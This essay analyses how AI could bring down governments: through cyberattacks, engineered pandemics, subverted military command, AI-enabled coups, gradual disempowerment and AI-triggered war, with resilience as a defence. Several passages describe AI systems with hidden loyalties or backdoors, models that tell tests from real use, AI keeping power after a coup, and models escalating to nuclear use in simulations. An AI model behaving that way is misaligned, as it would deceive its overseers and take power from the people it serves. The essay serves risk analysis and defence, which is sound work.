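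Finally, defenders will have AI too, so future attacks may do less damage than past ones suggest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Much probably depends on the organisation. A large software company can use AI to find and fix its flaws within days, while a small waterworks may rely on a controller whose maker no longer exists to fix it. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that human and organisational change, more than AI's capabilities, will determine how quickly AI affects society. If so, the delay may hurt defenders more, since criminal gangs can adopt new tools without formal procurement. Defensive AI also needs deep access to the systems it protects, the kind of access that made CrowdStrike's faulty update so damaging.

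The objections mainly affect estimates of how long services would be out and how much people would suffer. They have less bearing on why soldiers obey, except in a scenario where AI replaces the soldiers or gives them their orders.

### From each scenario to a fallen government

| Scenario | Condition it could bring about | Route | Steps that lack evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm attack on networks | Forces unpaid or without orders | Payroll, supply records and communications fail | Keeping them down for months; soldiers leaving as a result |
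| Attack on power and water | Forces short of fuel and food, with families in distress | Lasting damage at many sites | Doing that damage by software; hardship turning into disobedience |
| Engineered pandemic | Forces too ill or frightened to act | Infection spreads through barracks and ministries | Making and spreading the disease; how much absence a modern state can stand |
| Subversion of military command | Forces disarmed, or obeying somebody else | False orders, or control of autonomous weapons | Getting into many separate systems at once |
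| Coup by insiders using AI | Forces obey the plotters, who are ready to rule | AI does the work of people who might refuse | Armies made up largely of AI; plotters keeping control of it |
| Slow handover of the state to AI | None at first, because the forces obey | Rulers stop needing citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers | People never taking the powers back |
| War triggered by AI | Defeat, invasion, or physical destruction of the state | False alarm, misplaced blame or rapid escalation | AI being the cause; how any state would fare after a large nuclear war |

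A network attack could most plausibly weaken an army by stopping its pay. When criminals hacked Costa Rica's finance ministry in 2022, they disabled its payroll system, and thousands of teachers were underpaid or not paid at all. Some protested in the streets, but the government was never in danger. Somali soldiers and Afghan police had gone unpaid for months or longer when their governments fell, so an attacker would have to keep a payroll broken for a long time while officials looked for another way to pay. An emergency cash payment of $1,000 to each of the roughly 1.3 million active-duty US troops would take $1.3 billion in banknotes, and over $2 trillion is in circulation.

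Losing electricity and water would do more harm to soldiers' families and eventually make it hard to fuel an army's trucks. But Baghdad did not revolt when it lost power and water in 1991, and Ukraine's army has fought through four winters of attacks on the grid. An attack on the grid would have to cause a long outage, and that outage would then have to bring down the state, which those outages did not.

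An epidemic could disable loyal military units. In March 2020 COVID-19 spread through the American aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* and infected about 1,200 of its 4,800 crew. Only one sailor died, but the ship spent about two months in Guam. A much deadlier disease could disable many bases at once, and the police would catch it too. The government could then lose control of parts of its territory without any mutiny if too few people recovered in time to replace the dead and the sick.

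Several attacks together could succeed where each would fail alone. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) claims that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that those harms will do much more damage together than separately, and that the total will amount to a catastrophe. He assumes that no AI or government dominates the world and that change stays slow enough for people to follow, so his argument doesn't depend on a hostile superintelligence. History supports the second claim fairly well. Afghanistan's army was unpaid, had lost its foreign backer and faced a rival ready to govern, all in the same summer. Bales is concerned with catastrophes that destroy humanity's long-term potential, which are much worse than the fall of a state, and he argues only that his route is plausible enough to study. He deliberately leaves out the ways AI might help, such as better cyber defence, so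 his argument can't show that the harms would happen faster than they could be repaired.

### Giving orders to somebody else's army

An attacker who took over a state's chain of command could bring about its collapse without causing hunger. On 16 March 2022, hackers put a fake video on a Ukrainian news site in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. The fake was crude, Zelensky quickly answered with a real video, and there was no wave of surrenders. AI now makes far better fakes, which would probably work best on an army that was already confused, as Italy's was in September 1943. But soldiers who know their officers can ask them whether an order is real.

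An attacker who found a flaw in the software of one type of autonomous drone might disable every drone of that type, or turn them on their owners. Armies buy equipment from many suppliers and keep important networks apart, so disabling most of an army's weapons this way would take as much work as attacking many different power companies. Using one AI model in most of those weapons would save money but remove that protection, because they would all share the same weaknesses.

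AI researchers use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. This differs from a government losing control of its forces, but in an army that ran mostly on AI the two could be the same event. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access, resources and permission to act that a single trigger could cause a loss of control. It might be an AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend, or an ordinary malfunction. They think it highly unlikely that society could avoid the threat forever, since the incentives to use AI in armies and infrastructure are strong and no one can rule out malfunctions in advance. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not estimate how likely any particular scenario is.

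They advise limiting what an AI can do and is allowed to do in a given setting, without waiting for proof that its goals are safe. An AI that recommends targets but cannot fire can do much less damage than one that can fire. Armies will find these limits hard to keep in a war, because the side that waits for human approval may shoot second.

### Coups that need fewer people

People have stopped many coups by refusing to cooperate. In March 1920, right-wing troops led by Wolfgang Kapp and General Walther von Lüttwitz seized Berlin's government quarter. The national bank would not give them money, senior officials ignored them and workers called a general strike. The coup's leaders gave up within five days. In December 2024, the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force, lawmakers got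 inside and voted the decree down, and martial law ended after about six hours. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half failed.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this need for cooperation, because loyal AI systems would not stall. Hidden loyalties and exclusive access to the best AI could both become more dangerous as AI takes over AI research. An AI with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to later systems it helps build, including military ones. A company or agency whose AI speeds up its own research might pull far ahead of everyone else, giving a few people there vast numbers of AI systems with expert skills in strategy, hacking and weapons design.

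A plot is less likely to succeed when it needs more people to cooperate. Suppose it needs twenty unit commanders and each has a 90 per cent chance of going along. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty cooperate is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If a single AI commands all twenty units and is just as likely to cooperate, the chance is 90 per cent. Real commanders watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, and a plot may survive a few refusals. But if the AI is built to refuse illegal orders and does so nine times out of ten, the chance of success falls to 10 per cent, and the plotter can't look for a more willing colonel.

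To prevent coups, Davidson and colleagues want AI companies and governments to agree that AI will not help anyone seize power illegally, outsiders to check models for hidden loyalties, and no single official to command a large share of a country's military AI. They also suggest buying military systems from several suppliers, which would help against hackers too.

The largest obstacle for a plotter today is that armies still consist of people. The United States is moving quickly towards autonomous forces. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the country's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for firming up the plan, Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm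 up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command is still being set up, and a headquarters for drones is far from being a force that could occupy Washington without soldiers.

The rules are unsettled as well. Pentagon policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, which leaves much to whoever decides what is appropriate. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel approved rules on both this summer. Rules written now could determine how many people a future president would need to use force.

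A plotter also has to trust the AI. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, an online post about the study, argued that anybody who uses AI to seize power makes it very easy for the AI to keep that power, because the plotter can't easily have people supervise it at the same time. This risk should deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one might go ahead and leave the AI in control of the country.

The idea that AI models could have hidden loyalties has some experimental support. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to behave well until they saw a trigger and then misbehave, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In a 2025 experiment led by Samuel Marks, four teams tried to discover a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a model. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which had no access to the model's inner workings or training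 data, failed. An army that buys AI without that access would be in the fourth team's position.

The main disagreement is over whether a leader could replace soldiers with loyal machines without being stopped. The leader would first need generals to accept the machines, legislators to pay for them and engineers to build them, and all these people can see what is happening. Davidson and colleagues answer that each step could be legal and look sensible, especially if a foreign rival is doing the same. Armies have often accepted new weapons that reduced the number of soldiers they needed. They have much less often accepted a weapon that answered only to the president, and officers asked to accept one would have an obvious reason to object. The argument that AI could enable a coup is therefore weak for the next few months, but much stronger for a country that has already automated most of its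 army, where the coup itself could take hours.

### A state that no longer needs its citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask why governments and economies serve people as well as they do. People influence institutions by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because institutions need them. A state needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. If it treats them badly enough, its revenue falls, its police may refuse orders, and people may eventually revolt. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. If AI does the work, this pressure on governments fades, even if elections continue. A government that lives on taxes from automated companies would resemble an oil state, which has less need to listen to its citizens.

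They expect the process to spread between institutions. Companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence laws, and AI-made culture could persuade people that handing over more decisions is wise. If the process goes far enough, people might be unable to meet even their basic needs.

For a long time, gradual disempowerment would make a government less likely to lose control. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers ended the tsar's rule because they did not want to shoot their neighbours, but machines could carry out such orders. Oil workers joined the strikes that helped to bring down the shah of Iran, and robots would not have. The danger is that citizens would lose their last means of removing a bad government, even while public services kept working.

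Davidson thinks this risk is less distinct. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, he argues that its most convincing versions either depend on AI having the wrong goals or end with power concentrated in a few people, and that both dangers are already recognised. If AI assistants serve their owners, people could use them to manage their investments, follow politics and notice when they were losing influence. A defender of the theory can reply that a ministry's AI might serve the ministry but no particular person, just as British officials still act in the king's name though he decides very little. But English kings noticed when they were losing power, since Parliament's army fought and beheaded Charles I and an invasion drove out James II.

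Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios such as Kulveit and colleagues' include feedback that worsens disempowerment but neglect resistance that would slow it, such as protest, political movements and dislike of the technology. He expects major conflict over AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems exist, because people act on what they believe is coming. He calls such a sudden break a "social singularity". His argument relies on sociological theory and analogies with earlier technologies, which he offers as aids to thinking. If he is right, slow disempowerment is less likely, but political violence is more likely and, unlike disempowerment, could split a ruling group or an army.

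A slow handover could also make the fast scenarios more realistic. If a country's waterworks, tax office and army had all lost the staff who could run them by hand, it would have no fallback in an attack. Firms are already adopting AI agents faster than they are learning to supervise them. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which nearly a quarter of companies using AI said they used agents at least moderately, and only one in five said they had a mature way of governing them.

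### A war that AI starts

War helped bring down most of the eight governments that lost control. If AI caused a large war, that war could create several of the conditions at once, and there is ample precedent for war leading to collapse.

The missing evidence is about how the war would start. A military AI might mistake a harmless event for an attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If the system had responded automatically, nobody would have made that judgment. Governments might also blame the wrong country for a cyberattack or an engineered disease, as players feared in RAND's crisis games. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models run simulated countries, and all five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, occasionally using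 nuclear weapons. But this was a game, with no generals to overrule the models. AI could also prevent wars by improving early warning. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, although the agreement provides no way to verify compliance.

A nuclear war between large powers has no full precedent, since Hiroshima could still draw on the rest of Japan for help. In 1979 the US Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a full Soviet attack would kill between 70 and 160 million of about 220 million Americans. A government that lost its capital, its communications and a third of its people at once could lose control even if every soldier stayed obedient. Surviving garrisons might hold their own districts, but nobody knows whether they would answer to a president or to each other. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated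 in 2022 that soot from a war between the United States and Russia could also ruin harvests and kill more than 5 billion people worldwide. Countries that were not bombed would then face famine, with no undamaged region to send them food. Of the seven scenarios, this one needs the fewest further assumptions to end in the collapse of a society and not just the fall of its government.

### Resilience as a defence

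Many measures that would shorten an outage are useful whether or not AI caused it. Bengio and colleagues argue that safeguards on AI models will not stop every incident, so they treat resilience as one layer of protection. They warn that testing models before release has become harder because some models can distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities may go unnoticed. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed. Spare transformers and manual controls largely avoid that dilemma because a country will need them for storms anyway.

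Kapoor and colleagues want resilience to be central, and call it "the most neglected component today". They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they think trying to keep them out of the wrong hands will not be enough. They criticise people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, including critics of the AI industry who think mainly about slowing progress, as well as people who would protect existing institutions from any change. Their article announces a research organisation, STABL, which plans to propose ways to strengthen resilience, so it offers an agenda rather than a tested programme. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that restricting powerful AI to a few organisations creates single points of failure.

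Jackson argues that resilience also helps a country compete. He borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", failures that are inevitable in complex systems with tightly connected parts, and expects AI to produce them regularly. The plausible incidents he draws on cost from millions to billions of dollars, and all fall well below a national catastrophe. A country that absorbs such losses cheaply could end up ahead of one that adopted AI sooner. The argument is persuasive for accidents, which aren't timed to coincide, but a deliberate attacker might trigger many small failures on the same day.

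The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* compares AI with electricity, which became safe as people added layers of protection. Fuses and wiring codes made houses much safer, but they protect against faults and weren't designed to resist an attacker who studies them. The comparison also comes from a foundation tied to a company that sells AI. Emphasizing resilience moves some of the cost of AI's failures from the companies that build it to the hospitals and waterworks that have to withstand them.

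People who fear a superintelligent attacker object that it would get around any defence a country could build. They may be right, in which case only preventing such a system, or making it safe, would help. Against weaker attackers, the value of resilience depends on the country. The same cyberattack could cause a week of costly disruption in Denmark and something much worse in a country whose police are already unpaid. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to assess how vulnerable and how resilient a country is to advanced AI, because laboratory tests of a model are a poor guide to what it will do in a particular society.

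To resist a coup, a state needs enough people who can refuse an order, and AI suppliers and inspectors who do not all answer to the same person. Spare parts and paper lists would not help. Replacing the people who could refuse with automation would save money and make the state more efficient, but it would also make a coup easier. Governments that want both kinds of protection will have to pay for some soldiers, clerks and engineers they could do without on an ordinary day.
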